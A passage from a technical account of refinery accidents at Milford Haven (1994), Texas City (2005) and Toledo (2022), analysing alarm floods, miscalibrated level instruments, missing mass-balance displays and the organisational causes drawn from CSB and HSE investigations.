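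The unit had about 2,040 configured alarms. Of those in the DCS, 87 per cent had high priority, a rank that later industry guidance reserves for about 5 per cent, so the ranking gave operators almost no help in choosing which to answer. Many alarms only conveyed information and needed no action. *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion* (Purdum and Kerin, 2024) links this to computerised control systems still being new to the industry. Trish Kerin, who directs the IChemE Safety Centre, recalls that engineers put alarms on almost everything because it had become so easy to do.

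Later writers have sometimes confused these figures. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021), a review of spacecraft control rooms, applies the 87 per cent to the alarms active in the final 11 minutes. HSE's percentage describes how engineers had set up the system in advance, and the mix of priorities among the 275 alarms that afternoon may have been different.

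Some of the alarm records were also lost, so the total for the whole upset is unknown. The 275 alarms are a minimum for the accident as a whole and a good measure only of its last few minutes. For the hours before that, Human Factors 101 gives an estimated rate of more than one alarm every two to three seconds, about the same as the measured rate at the end. This estimate is best treated as a rough indication that the alarm flood was long, not as evidence that the rate was constant from the storm onwards. HSE's guidance, *Why is alarm management an issue?*, likewise describes a barrage of alarms lasting five hours.

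The flare drum's alarm, the one that warned of the coming rupture, sounded at 12:56 and looked the same as hundreds of others. If the estimate is roughly right, between 540 and 810 more alarms sounded in the next 27 minutes. This flood of alarms is a convincing explanation for why the crew missed the one from the flare drum.

The flood of alarms explains less about why the operators misread the valve's position. The DCS had no alarm for a valve that was shut while it appeared to be open, because all its signals for that valve were consistent. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to notice the empty splitter, but they would still have had to connect it to the valve themselves. Accounts of Milford Haven that treat it purely as an alarm problem leave out the longer-lasting mistake of believing the valve was open.

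### The pump that no longer started by itself

The missed alarm would have mattered less a few years earlier, when the flare drum had an automatic pump-out system. Pumps sent any liquid that collected to slops tanks, which hold waste oil for reprocessing, at about 221 cubic metres an hour. The company then changed the system to return the liquid to the FCCU's recovery section instead, at about 7 cubic metres an hour. The change was meant to save hydrocarbons and the cost of reprocessing them, according to *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020).

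Removing 7 cubic metres an hour was enough for the small amounts of liquid that reach a flare drum on an ordinary day. In the 27 minutes between the alarm and the explosion, that rate would have removed about 3 cubic metres, while the original system could have removed about 99. For comparison, 20 tonnes of this kind of liquid take up about 31 cubic metres, assuming a density of 650 kilograms per cubic metre. These figures suggest that with the original system the drum would have overflowed much later, if at all. They do not prove that it would have prevented the accident, since that depends on how fast liquid was entering the drum.

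The high-rate route to the slops tanks still existed, but it no longer came into use automatically. An operator had to bring it into use by hand, and could know it was needed only by noticing the drum's level or its alarm. HSE's failure rate of one in ten for such tasks assumes a well-designed alarm system, so the rate must be far higher during an alarm flood.

The modification also returned the drum's liquid to the process. This made good economic sense in normal running, but with the debutaniser blocked, it sent liquid back towards the source of the overflow, a part of the plant that already could not get rid of it. According to the Joint Research Centre, nobody could produce a record of a safety assessment for the change. In a formal study, engineers would have considered what happens when a large quantity of liquid reaches the drum, which would soon have led them to examine the pumping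 rate. At Toledo in 2022, liquid again overflowed into pipes meant for gas, this time in the refinery's fuel gas system.

### A control room without an overview

The information needed to find the shut valve was in the control room, but it was spread across different screens. HSE found that the screens did not provide the necessary overviews of the process. An operator could look at the debutaniser or the splitter in detail, but no display showed the vessels side by side with the flows between them. On such a display, the combination of 79 per cent, zero and a valve shown as fully open would have looked wrong.

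A person who stands back from the immediate work can sometimes make up for a missing display. Managers were present that day, but they took on hands-on tasks. Everyone was occupied with the compressor or the next alarm, and nobody had the job of asking whether the separate problems had a common cause. In one account of Three Mile Island, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the right valve. Milford Haven had plenty of experienced people, but they were too busy helping with individual tasks to give the wider problem the attention that such a suggestion requires.

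If the operators had shut down the FCCU, they would not have needed to diagnose the fault. HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures. Kerin notes that the staff were trying to hold this unit steady while managing an emergency elsewhere in the refinery, and that few crews could do both. Kerin also credits them with handling the storm and the first fire very well, and adds that some units are more dangerous to shut down than to keep running. The decision to continue was probably defensible at 8:30, when the upset looked temporary, but by late morning the debutaniser had repeatedly vented to the flare and the compressor would not stay on. The operators' training had not prepared them for an upset that lasted this long, and they had little guidance on when to shut the unit down.

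### HSE's recommendations

In light of the empty splitter, HSE recommended that display systems include an overview of the state of the process and, where appropriate, summaries of the mass and volume balances. An operator facing an alarm every few seconds has no time to work out these balances, but a computer can update them every second. The summary still depends on the meters that feed it, so at Milford Haven it would have needed to cover both columns to be useful.

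HSE also recommended training staff to do simple volume and mass balance checks themselves whenever a unit has problems with flow or level. The training should come with an assessment of how people perform their actual roles under high stress, and with clear guidance on when to begin a controlled or emergency shutdown. An operator who finds that 200 cubic metres are missing also needs to know that stopping the feed is an acceptable response.

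HSE called for a formal hazard study of modifications and for effective removal of liquid from flare drums. Marsh extends the hazard study to changes made during an emergency, which would include a drain improvised from a steam hose. Marsh also proposes that a critical high level in the drum should promptly start pumping fast enough to prevent overfilling.

HSE recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest and that the number of alarms not exceed what they can effectively monitor. It also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. The last recommendation applies even where alarms are few and screens are good, because an operator can still miss an alarm.

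## Texas City, 2005: a tower filling while its level reading fell

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it and let none out. The liquid overflowed, spouted from a vent stack and exploded at 1:20 p.m., killing 15 people and injuring 180. The board operator had believed that the tower held about 8 feet (2.4 metres) of liquid, but by 1:04 p.m. it held 158 feet (48 metres). Unlike the operators at Milford Haven, who had believed that a shut outlet valve was open, the board operator at Texas City knew that the outlet valve was shut.

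The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Its investigators held 370 interviews, tested the instruments and recovered control-system data from five years of earlier start-ups, which can be compared with the start-up on the day of the accident.

### The tower and the blowdown stack

The tower, called the raffinate splitter, was 170 feet (52 metres) tall and 12.5 feet (3.8 metres) across. It separated raffinate, a petrol-like liquid, into a light product that left the top as vapour and a heavy product that left the base through a control valve. A furnace heated the incoming feed and the liquid at the base. The written start-up procedure required operators to put the control loop for the liquid level at the base in automatic mode, with a set point of 50 per cent, so that heavy raffinate would flow to storage as feed came in.

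The tower's three relief valves discharged into a blowdown drum, which dated from the plant's 1950s design and had a stack that opened straight to the air. Modern refineries normally send such discharges to a flare. BP engineers had proposed in 2002 to connect the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. The drum and stack together could hold about 22,800 gallons (86,000 litres), and the tower could hold nearly seven times as much.

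### From 2:15 a.m. to 1:20 p.m.

The night lead operator began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. from a small control room near the equipment. The operator let the level reading pass 50 per cent and stopped the feed at 99 per cent, as crews on this unit often did. The CSB later calculated that the tower then held about 13 feet of liquid, 4 feet more than the transmitter could measure. The operator left the outlet valve closed for the day shift and went home about an hour early.

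The day board operator took over shortly after 6:00 from a night board operator who had been running two other units and knew little about the filling. The logbook entry was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The day board operator took this to mean that only the tower contained liquid, although the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers and pipes. The night lead operator had not marked any completed steps in the written procedure.

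A misunderstanding then kept the outlet closed. Managers at a morning meeting believed the raffinate storage tanks were full and concluded that the start-up could not go ahead, but nobody told the crew. When operators discussed by phone and radio where to send the products, the board operator understood that no heavy raffinate should go to storage. The outside operators thought the restriction applied to light raffinate and set their valves to send it into the heavy product line.

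Feed restarted at 9:51, and operators lit two furnace burners at 9:55. By 10:10, feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day. At 10:47, the only day supervisor with experience of the unit left because of a family emergency, and no qualified person took over. Operators lit two more burners at 11:16.

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower reached 33 psi. The rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen left at the top, but the crew thought the base had overheated, as it had in earlier start-ups. They opened a vent to the blowdown drum and cut the furnace fuel. The board operator was also concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving, and started to open the outlet valve at 12:42. Flow began at 12:59, and by 1:04 more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it.

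These responses would have been sensible for a hot tower with a normal level, but the tower held 140 feet of liquid, and two of them hastened the overflow. Venting lowered the pressure and therefore the liquid's boiling point. Opening the outlet sent hot raffinate through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, which soon reached 260°F (127°C).

The height of the liquid depends on its density as well as its mass:

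h = M / (ρ × A)

Here M is the mass in the tower, ρ its average density and A the tower's cross-section. After 1:04, M fell slowly. The net outflow of 7,000 barrels a day would have lowered the level by only about 2 feet in ten minutes. Heating reduced ρ proportionally faster than the outflow reduced M. Vapour bubbles that had been collapsing in the cold liquid above them also began to survive and push the liquid upwards. CSB calculated that less than 0.1 per cent of the liquid had to boil to force the rest over the top.

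At about 1:14 liquid spilled into the overhead pipe, which ran 148 feet down the outside of the tower to the relief valves. Water exerts 0.433 psi per foot of depth, and cold raffinate is 0.67 times as dense, so a full pipe added about 43 psi (148 × 0.433 × 0.67). This raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 psi to about 64, above their settings of 40 to 42, and all three opened.

In six minutes the tower's relief valves passed about 51,900 gallons (196,500 litres) into the blowdown system. Some of it drained to the sewer, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack. The operators were still checking for trapped gas or a lack of liquid returning to the top of the tower when they learned of the overflow by radio. They shut off the furnace fuel five seconds before the explosion, but nobody stopped the feed. An idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The dead were all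 contractors who were not needed for the start-up. They had been working in or near temporary trailers, as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the blowdown drum.

### Why the reading fell

The tower's level transmitter used a displacer, a weight hung in the liquid. It covered a span of only 5 feet, from about 4 feet above the bottom of the tower to 9 feet. The liquid pushes up on it with this force:

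force = ρ × g × a × s

where a is the displacer's cross-section and s the length under the liquid. The transmitter converts the force to a percentage using a density that a technician has set. With the displacer fully covered, s is fixed and the reading becomes

reading = 100 × (ρ / ρ₁₀₀)

where ρ₁₀₀ is the density at which a covered displacer reads exactly 100 per cent.

CSB's workshop tests put ρ₁₀₀ at a specific gravity of 0.705, so cold raffinate, at 0.67, would give a reading of about 95 per cent with the displacer covered. At 300°F (149°C), the temperature at the base when the tower overflowed, the specific gravity was about 0.55. This gives 78 per cent, which matches the reading on the board operator's screen at 1:04 p.m. All morning, the supposed level reading followed the temperature of the liquid around the displacer, falling as the furnace heated the tower.

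The first column of heights below shows the level implied by the reading, and the second shows CSB's reconstruction. The last column is a simple estimate that starts from 13.3 feet at 9:51 and assumes that 20,000 barrels a day flowed in and nothing flowed out.

| Time | Reading | Implied height | Reconstructed height | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 97% | 8.9 ft | about 13 ft | 13 ft |
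| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 ft | 67 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft | 89 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft | 122 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft | 133 ft (at 12:59, when outflow began) |

The false level reading fell by about 19 points over three hours. The board operator expected a fall, because in earlier start-ups the level had dropped as liquid circulated into other equipment and the tower warmed up. Had the reading frozen instead, it might eventually have looked odd.

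Nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid. Technicians said they did not have access to the data sheets because an engineer kept them in an office. Operators had reported the transmitter as faulty before the start-up. During the maintenance period, workers replaced the leaking valves that had prevented its repair, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter.

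If the level transmitter had been correctly calibrated for hot raffinate, it would have read at or above 100 per cent while liquid covered its displacer. The operator would have known that the level was off the scale, but not whether the tower held 10 feet or 150. A pressure sensor at the base could have shown the difference. *Question 57*, an answer published by AFPM, the American refiners' association, suggests installing one on the suction side of the bottom pumps as an inexpensive way to detect liquid above the level transmitter. At an assumed average specific gravity of 0.6, 8 feet of raffinate adds about 2 psi at the base and 140 feet adds about 36.

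### Two silent alarms and a dirty sight glass

The transmitter's high-level alarm, set at 72 per cent, sounded at 3:09 a.m. The night shift acknowledged it, and it stayed active until the explosion. Crews routinely filled the tower past 72 per cent during start-ups, so the alarm indicated only that one was under way.

A float-type switch, wired independently of the transmitter, should have sounded an alarm at 7.9 feet, equivalent to 78 per cent, but never did. The CSB found its internal parts worn, misaligned and binding. Operators had reported problems with it several times in the previous two years, and the maintenance system listed repair orders as closed when workers had not finished the repairs. The board operator took the lack of an alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped.

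Knowing the switch's set point would have given the operator reason to reject that inference. With the transmitter at 97 per cent, a working switch set at 78 would already have triggered its alarm, so the absence of that alarm at 9:51 meant that either the switch or the transmitter was wrong. But the set point did not appear in the procedure, the control system or the training materials.

A full sight glass would have shown that the liquid was above the transmitter's range. But residue had made the glass unreadable for years, and the board operator, who knew this, did not send anyone to look.

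The blowdown drum's high-level alarm also failed, because its float had a hole in it. Technicians tested the alarm every six months by pushing the float up with a rod, which showed that the switch worked but not that the float would rise in liquid. When the tower pressure jumped at 1:14, the board operator announced over the radio that the drum alarm had not sounded, and kept treating the problem as trapped gas. Another broken alarm had already supported the wrong diagnosis earlier that day.

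The explosion set off hundreds of alarms at 1:20:04, including the one for the drum. Before the explosion, the board operator had too few alarms, and the one that worked had lost its meaning through routine use, whereas at Milford Haven an alarm flood had hidden the important warning.

BP had relied on the tower's level transmitter and alarm in its safety case, and a review of the relief system cited them as reasons why overfilling was not a credible event. Yet neither was on the refinery's list of critical instruments, which had priority for testing. The tower also had no trip to stop the feed when the liquid level was high, a safeguard that HSE had recommended after Milford Haven.

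### How fast the tower filled

The feed rate and the tower's diameter are enough to calculate how fast the level was rising. For a vessel with straight sides, with flows measured by volume and density constant:

dh/dt = (F_in − F_out) / A

A barrel is 5.61 cubic feet, so 20,000 barrels a day is about 4,680 cubic feet an hour. A tower 12.5 feet across has a cross-section of about 123 square feet. With nothing leaving, the level rises at 4,680/123, or 38 feet (11.6 metres) an hour. At that rate, liquid would cross the transmitter's span in eight minutes.

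In the table, the estimate matches CSB's reconstruction exactly at 11:16 but falls below it later, mainly because it leaves out the expansion of the heated liquid. CSB calculated from the recorded flows that the level at 1:13 p.m. would have been 143 feet if the liquid were cold, and 161 feet with expansion.

The calculation would have shown the tower filling even with a faulty flow meter. The outflow meter indicated about 4,100 barrels a day although the valve was shut. Subtracting that false flow still leaves a net inflow of 15,900 barrels a day, enough to raise the level about 30 feet an hour. Unlike the imbalance at Milford Haven, this one was too large for a false flow reading to hide. Even a crude display using the wrong data would have contradicted the falling level reading within ten or fifteen minutes.

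An operator who believed that the heat exchangers and pipes were empty might at first have resisted that conclusion and assumed that the missing liquid was filling them. That explanation would soon have become implausible, because by 12:59 about 110,000 gallons (415,000 litres) had gone in since the restart, over two-thirds of the tower's total volume.

The control system showed the flow into the unit on one screen and the flows of product out of it on another, and it did not calculate the difference. The board operator had 16 screen windows to arrange for three process units and no particular reason to put those two screens side by side. The procedure did not mention a mass balance, and the training did not explain how to do one. Eight years earlier, HSE had recommended to the British refining industry, including BP, that control-room displays include balance summaries.

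The board operator considered the tower safe as long as the level reading stayed within the transmitter's range, which it did all morning. The operator also knew that feed was going in and that the valve was shut, and could in principle have noticed, without any display, that this contradicted the falling reading. In hindsight, it is easy to calculate how fast the level was rising by dividing the feed rate of 4,680 cubic feet per hour by the tower's cross-section of 123 square feet.

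### One board operator after 29 straight shifts

BP estimated that running the three units in steady operation took a board operator about 10.5 hours of each 12-hour shift. On 23 March the board operator was also starting up the tower. Reviews at the refinery in 1999 and 2001 had called for a second board operator during start-ups, but managers provided one only for certain stages, not including this stage. Two experienced technicians who normally supported the unit were working elsewhere that day.

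The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and reported sleeping five to six hours a night instead of the preferred seven. CSB calculated a sleep debt of 43.5 hours from these figures and concluded that fatigue had probably contributed. That is plausible, but records of earlier start-ups suggest that fatigue was not the main reason for the high level, since other crews had also filled the tower past the transmitter's range. Fatigue better explains what happened after 12:41, when the whole crew kept trying to relieve the pressure without asking what was causing it. Even then, its effect is hard to distinguish from an ordinary misdiagnosis, since the supervisor who had gone home also suggested opening a vent when phoning in shortly after 1:00.

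Training had shrunk along with staffing. Between 1998 and 2004 the refinery's training budget fell by half, and its central training staff went from 28 people to eight. Computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching. They covered facts such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, but did not prepare operators for an overfilled tower. Other BP sites used simulators, and the Texas City training department had been asking for them since 2000 without success. Without a simulator, operators on this unit learned about start-ups mostly from the few that happened while they were on shift.

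### What earlier start-ups had taught

Operators had learned from those start-ups to keep the level high. The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups of the tower between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one that ended in the accident. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one. Operators also often ran the outlet valve in manual mode, against procedure.

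Operators had a practical reason for keeping the level high. It tended to swing widely during start-up, and if it fell too low, the bottom pump could lose its flow to the furnace. That might damage the furnace tubes or shut the furnace down and end the start-up. A high level caused no such trouble. Records of the 19 start-ups show that the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours in total, and the low-level alarm for about five.

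Each successful start-up made the practice look safer than it was. Once the liquid rose above 9 feet, nobody could see how high it was, so an operator who nearly overfilled the tower would have had no way of knowing. BP's documents gave no upper limit for the level and did not describe what would happen if the tower overflowed. Managers could have examined the same computer records as the CSB, but engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the deviations.

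An earlier accident in the same unit could have corrected this impression. In February 1994, five months before Milford Haven, another tower there filled up because of a blockage at its bottom pumps. Its level reading stuck at 91 per cent while operators struggled for 24 hours to lower the level. Relief valves opened and a large cloud of vapour escaped from the same blowdown system, but it did not ignite. Amoco, which then owned the refinery, investigated and listed nine actions. It left four unfinished, and the review of the blowdown drum led to no changes.

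### BP's explanation and CSB's

BP's interim report, published in May 2005, found that failures by staff before and during the start-up had led to the explosion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005). The company's final report, *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), followed on 9 December. It still listed the failure to follow procedures as a critical factor and, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), said this had "greatly increased" the consequences of the explosion. But it also acknowledged that the interim report had not addressed root causes, and added several. In March 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

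BP was right that following the procedure would very probably have prevented the accident, even with the faulty transmitter. In automatic mode with a set point of 50 per cent, the loop opens the outlet whenever the reading is above 50. The covered displacer never read below 78 during the filling. For the reading to drop to 50 with the displacer still covered, the liquid's specific gravity would have had to fall to about 0.35, far below that of anything in the tower. The loop would therefore have kept draining the tower until the liquid came back within range. If the storage tanks really had no room, the correct course was not to start, as the morning meeting had concluded.

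This account correctly identifies the action that would have stopped the accident, but it doesn't adequately explain why nobody took it. Breaking the procedure was normal on this unit, among supervisors as well as operators. Crews had departed from it in most of the previous start-ups, supervisors had signed for equipment checks that nobody had completed, and managers had certified the procedure as up to date every year. The day before the accident, a supervisor stopped technicians from testing the alarms because there was no time.

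CSB's explanation accounts much better for that pattern and for the failure of so many safeguards at once. But most of the conditions it describes also existed during the earlier start-ups, which did not end in an explosion. On 23 March, unlike in the earlier start-ups, the outlet stayed shut for more than three hours because of a misunderstood instruction. Poor communication between shifts and crews made such a misunderstanding likely, but not certain on any given day. CSB's evidence is strongest where it can trace a particular problem in the control room to a decision, as with the missing second board operator or the unfinished repairs. Its criticism of the company's directors in London rests on a longer chain of causes, including budget cuts of 25 per cent and the use of personal injury rates as the measure of safety, and the records cannot show that different directors would have prevented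 this overflow.

The organisational explanation is more useful for prevention, though, because disciplining or replacing the crew would have left the next one with the same transmitter, screens and habits. On 13 December 2005, four days after BP released its final report, another distillation tower overfilled during a start-up, at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Its outlet valve was closed and its newly installed level transmitter had failed. Liquid reached the fuel gas system, as also happened at Toledo in 2022, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

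## Toledo, 2022: naphtha mistaken for water solution during an alarm flood

On 20 September 2022, a vapour cloud caught fire at another BP refinery, in Oregon, Ohio, just east of Toledo. It killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, who had been draining a drum that was overflowing with naphtha. The drum normally held only gas, and any liquid that collected there was usually a water-based solution that does not burn. About an hour earlier, the board operators had sent naphtha into a unit connected to the drum without realising where it would end up, so they did not warn the people outside. According to the CSB's report, the damage, including lost use of the refinery, came to about $597 million.

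### From the crude tower to the fuel gas drum

The crude tower, a large distillation column, separated crude oil into products. Naphtha left the top as vapour, condensed and collected in an overhead drum. From there it normally went to a hydrotreater and the coker gas plant. A third line led to storage.

In the coker gas plant, naphtha ran down an absorber tower and absorbed sulphur compounds from gas from other units. Part of the naphtha flowed from the base of the tower to the hydrotreater's feed drum. The cleaned gas went to the fuel gas drum, which supplied furnaces and boilers across the refinery. A bypass line could carry gas from the tower's gas inlet straight to the fuel gas drum, so if liquid in the tower rose as high as the inlet, it could flow backwards into the bypass.

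### The morning leak and the decision to keep running

During maintenance in 2022, BP replaced the instrument that measured the water at the bottom of the overhead drum. On the new instrument, a reading of 69 per cent, rather than 100, meant that water was spilling into the naphtha outlet, but nobody told the operators. On 19 September, the evening before the accident, a board operator partly closed the drum's water valve, and by 11:45 p.m. the reading had climbed to 69 and levelled off. Water was leaving with the naphtha, but the reading looked like a steady level with room to spare.

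The water disturbed the absorber tower, which sent surges of liquid towards the hydrotreater. Shortly after 7:00 a.m. a relief valve there began opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. At 7:48 outside operators asked to bypass the equipment. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, agreed at 7:55, but by then a leak had started so close to the bypass valve that no one could reach the valve. At 8:12 a small drain pipe broke off and released naphtha, which did not ignite. Operators shut down the hydrotreater.

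The coker gas plant could no longer send its naphtha to the hydrotreater, so the crew put the plant in bypass. They opened the bypass line and stopped the naphtha feed, but left the absorber tower's gas inlet open. At 1:30 p.m. an outside operator, as instructed, closed the outlet at the tower's base.

The crude tower kept running, and its naphtha could go only to storage. During the day shift, the tower's pressure exceeded the lowest relief valve setting 11 times. Between 3:00 and 4:00 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the unit down or putting it on hot circulation, in which the feed stops and the oil already inside keeps circulating at lower heat. They did neither. One participant summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it. CSB found no evidence that the night shift received the email's advice, which included lowering the furnace temperature.

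The managers had good reason to stop the unit, even without knowing what would happen that evening. By 3:00 p.m. the pressure had passed the relief setting eight times, and the overhead drum had been above its upper alarm limit for about two hours, though the tower was becoming steadier by 4:30. After the accident, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure, with hindsight, that would have required shutdown or circulation before noon that day.

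### What the board operators believed

One of the two night board operators had worked alone at the console for less than a month. The other had six years' experience and had come in to help. At 4:56 p.m. one of them began cutting the light crude oil, which made up about a third of the feed, and it reached zero within 15 minutes. Light crude contains more naphtha, so the operator expected less naphtha to reach the overhead drum.

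That might have worked if the change had been gradual. Instead, a pump automatically made up the difference with heavy crude, and the abrupt switch upset the tower about 40 minutes later. Temperatures rose and light material boiled off in a surge. The overhead drum filled from 65 to 89 per cent in under two minutes.

If the drum overfilled, liquid could reach a compressor and shut down another unit. The valve to storage was already wide open, so at 5:41 p.m. the board operators opened the naphtha valve to the coker gas plant. One of them later said that the hydrotreater's feed drum was only 36 per cent full, so it could store the excess even though the plant was down.

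They did not know that the day shift had closed the absorber tower's outlet, which cut the tower off from that feed drum. Even with the outlet open, the plan would have gained them little time. The feed drum held roughly 14,000 to 16,000 gallons, which left 9,000 to 10,000 gallons free. Naphtha was flowing in at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the top of the meter's range. At that rate, about 545 gallons (2,060 litres) a minute, it would have filled the free space in 19 minutes at most.

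With the outlet shut, the naphtha stayed in the absorber tower, and the tower's level reading reached 100 per cent in about 14 minutes. The operators also did not realise that the "bypassed" plant was still open to the fuel gas drum. Naphtha began running into the drum at 6:09.

BP had a written procedure that required the naphtha valve to stay shut while the plant was in bypass. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cited the company for failing to implement it. The operators broke the procedure by opening the valve, but they had no instructions for what else to do when the overhead drum was filling rapidly and the liquid had only one way out.

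### What the outside crews believed

At 6:16 p.m. a board operator radioed the outside operators to check the fuel gas drum. They found the level above the top of the sight glass and began draining the drum to the flare and the sewer. The board operator told them to drain it "as fast as you guys can".

The outside operators believed the liquid was amine solution, a water-based liquid that refineries use to remove hydrogen sulphide from gas. Amine solution can give off hydrogen sulphide, which is toxic, so the shift supervisor told them to keep breathing apparatus nearby and to wash the drained liquid down with water. These precautions were sensible for amine solution, but breathing apparatus does not protect against fire.

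The CSB concludes only that the brothers "may have believed" the liquid was amine solution, since investigators could not ask them. Both wore breathing apparatus, which fits that belief but does not prove it, because naphtha can also contain hydrogen sulphide. Statements from the colleagues who worked beside them are better evidence of what they thought.

The outside crew did not know that the board operators had opened the naphtha valve. The board operators had not connected this with the high level in the drum, so they reported the level by radio without saying what the liquid might be. If they had said that they were sending naphtha to the coker gas plant, the outside crew would have had a reason to question the amine explanation.

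Black smoke began coming from the crude unit's furnace at 6:20 p.m., which was another clue. Other furnaces and boilers soon began smoking too, because liquid fuel was reaching their burners. The refinery coordinator warned people by radio to keep away from the furnaces and at 6:27 called for the whole refinery to shut down. But the naphtha valve stayed open, and CSB's account records no warning to the brothers that the liquid in the drum was flammable.

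### A level meter set for the wrong liquid

The control room had enough information to tell naphtha from amine solution. The fuel gas drum had two level transmitters, both covering only its bottom 6 feet (1.8 metres). One used radar, which does not depend on density. The other measured differential pressure, and its calibration assumed a specific gravity of 0.998, which suits amine solution. Once liquid covered the whole span, the differential pressure reading depended only on the liquid's density, as at Texas City.

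BP's safety data sheet gives naphtha a specific gravity of 0.72, which predicts a reading of 72 per cent on the pressure instrument (0.72/0.998). The actual reading levelled off at about 67. Elsewhere in its report, CSB gives the specific gravity of the naphtha in the drum as approximately 0.67, which closely matches the reading, but it does not explain where that figure comes from, so the match may not be independent confirmation. Naphtha also varies in composition and becomes lighter when warm, which could account for the five-point difference. With either figure, the reading could never have reached 85 per cent, the level at which the radar instrument's upper alarm sounded, and the pressure instrument's own upper alarm did not sound.

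The false reading did less damage than it might have because the radar alarm worked. But nobody used the disagreement between the two instruments, which amounted to a measurement of density:

specific gravity = 0.998 × (pressure reading / radar reading)

The two readings should agree if the liquid is amine solution. With the radar at 100 and the pressure instrument at 67, the liquid is only 0.67 times as dense as amine solution, far too light for a water solution.

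The refinery has since added an alarm that sounds when the two readings differ by more than 10 percentage points. With liquid of this density, that happens when the radar reading passes about 30 per cent. Naphtha filled the 6-foot span in about seven minutes, so the alarm would have sounded about two minutes after the first naphtha arrived, well before anyone started draining.

### Why draining did not lower the level

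BP estimated that the fully open drain to the flare could carry about 9,800 barrels a day. With at least 18,700 coming in, the drum would still have gained 8,900 barrels a day, or 260 gallons (980 litres) a minute, until it overflowed into the fuel gas pipes.

The drain to the sewer could carry another 15,600 barrels a day if fully open. Together the two drains might have exceeded the inflow, but the inflow meter was at the top of its scale, so the true rate is unknown. An outside operator recalled opening the sewer drain only two or three turns at first. The drum was about 8 feet across and nearly 15 feet tall, so it held roughly 77 barrels above the top of the sight glass. Even in the best case, with an inflow of exactly 18,700 barrels a day and both drains fully open, the crew would have seen no progress for about 16 minutes, until the liquid came back into view.

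At about 6:32 p.m. the brothers opened two small valves that released liquid onto the ground. One valve was at the pressure instrument, and opening it disturbed the pressure the instrument was measuring, so the reading immediately dropped to zero. Three minutes later a board operator radioed that the level might have "broken", or begun to fall, but an outside operator soon reported that the sight glass still showed a high level.

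The brothers then removed a steel cover from a 2-inch maintenance valve on the side of the drum and opened the valve. By 6:39 a nearby gas detector had registered enough vapour to burn. Its horn sounded locally, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The cloud ignited at 6:46, probably at the crude unit's furnace. A board operator worked out where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve at 7:04, 83 minutes after the operators had opened it.

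### 3,712 alarms in 12 hours

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console for these units received 3,712 alarms, an average of one every 12 seconds. From about 7:00 a.m. until the fire, only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms. During the night shift, each ten-minute period had between 24 and 281. The peak rate was about as high as in the last minutes at Milford Haven, but at Toledo the alarm flood had already lasted most of the day. OSHA also cited BP for slow-loading screens at a control room console, which could delay an operator's response.

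The absorber tower's two high-level alarms sounded at 5:53 p.m. At 6:06 a board operator shelved them, temporarily removing them from the active list. Operators shelve alarms they already know about, and these two must have seemed to qualify because the operators were filling the plant on purpose. Three minutes later the tower overflowed into the bypass line.

In the 75 minutes before the fire, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources produced nearly half the alarms. The most frequent alarm was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the route the naphtha was taking. At 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on this alarm. An alarm that repeats every few seconds is easy to dismiss as a nuisance. CSB notes that the refinery could have reduced the repeats with a short delay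 or a deadband, which stops an alarm from resetting until the reading has moved well away from its limit.

The CSB concludes that the alarm flood contributed to the accident by delaying and confusing the operators' responses. The flood plausibly explains why they took six minutes to respond to the fuel gas drum's first alarm. But calling the outside crew sooner would only have led them to drain the drum sooner, with the same mistaken belief about what was in it. The flood does not explain the decision at 5:41, when the operators responded quickly to a real alarm but misunderstood the state of the coker gas plant. Its most serious effect was probably to leave them little time to reconsider that decision while the valve stayed open.

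### The near miss of 2019

The refinery had come close to the same accident on 13 November 2019, when it lost steam during a cold spell. The loss weakened the steam-driven pump that emptied the overhead drum. As the level rose, a board operator opened the same naphtha valve. Naphtha filled the absorber tower and ran through the open bypass into the fuel gas drum. The radar instrument read 100 per cent, and the pressure instrument stuck at about 65 per cent. The operators stopped the naphtha before it reached the furnaces and drained the drum without a fire.

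The absorber tower's outlet was open during the 2019 incident, so closing it in 2022 probably only hastened the overflow. The 2019 incident also shows that operators could trace the source during an upset. But the CSB gives no alarm rate for the 2019 incident, so comparing the two cannot show how much difference the alarm flood made in 2022.

BP's investigators used the Five Whys method, which involves starting from an event and repeatedly asking why it happened. They traced the causes to a blockage of ice-like solids in another part of the coker gas plant, and both of their recommendations dealt with that blockage. They proposed nothing to stop naphtha from overflowing through the bypass or to address the mismatched level readings, which the initial incident report had recorded.

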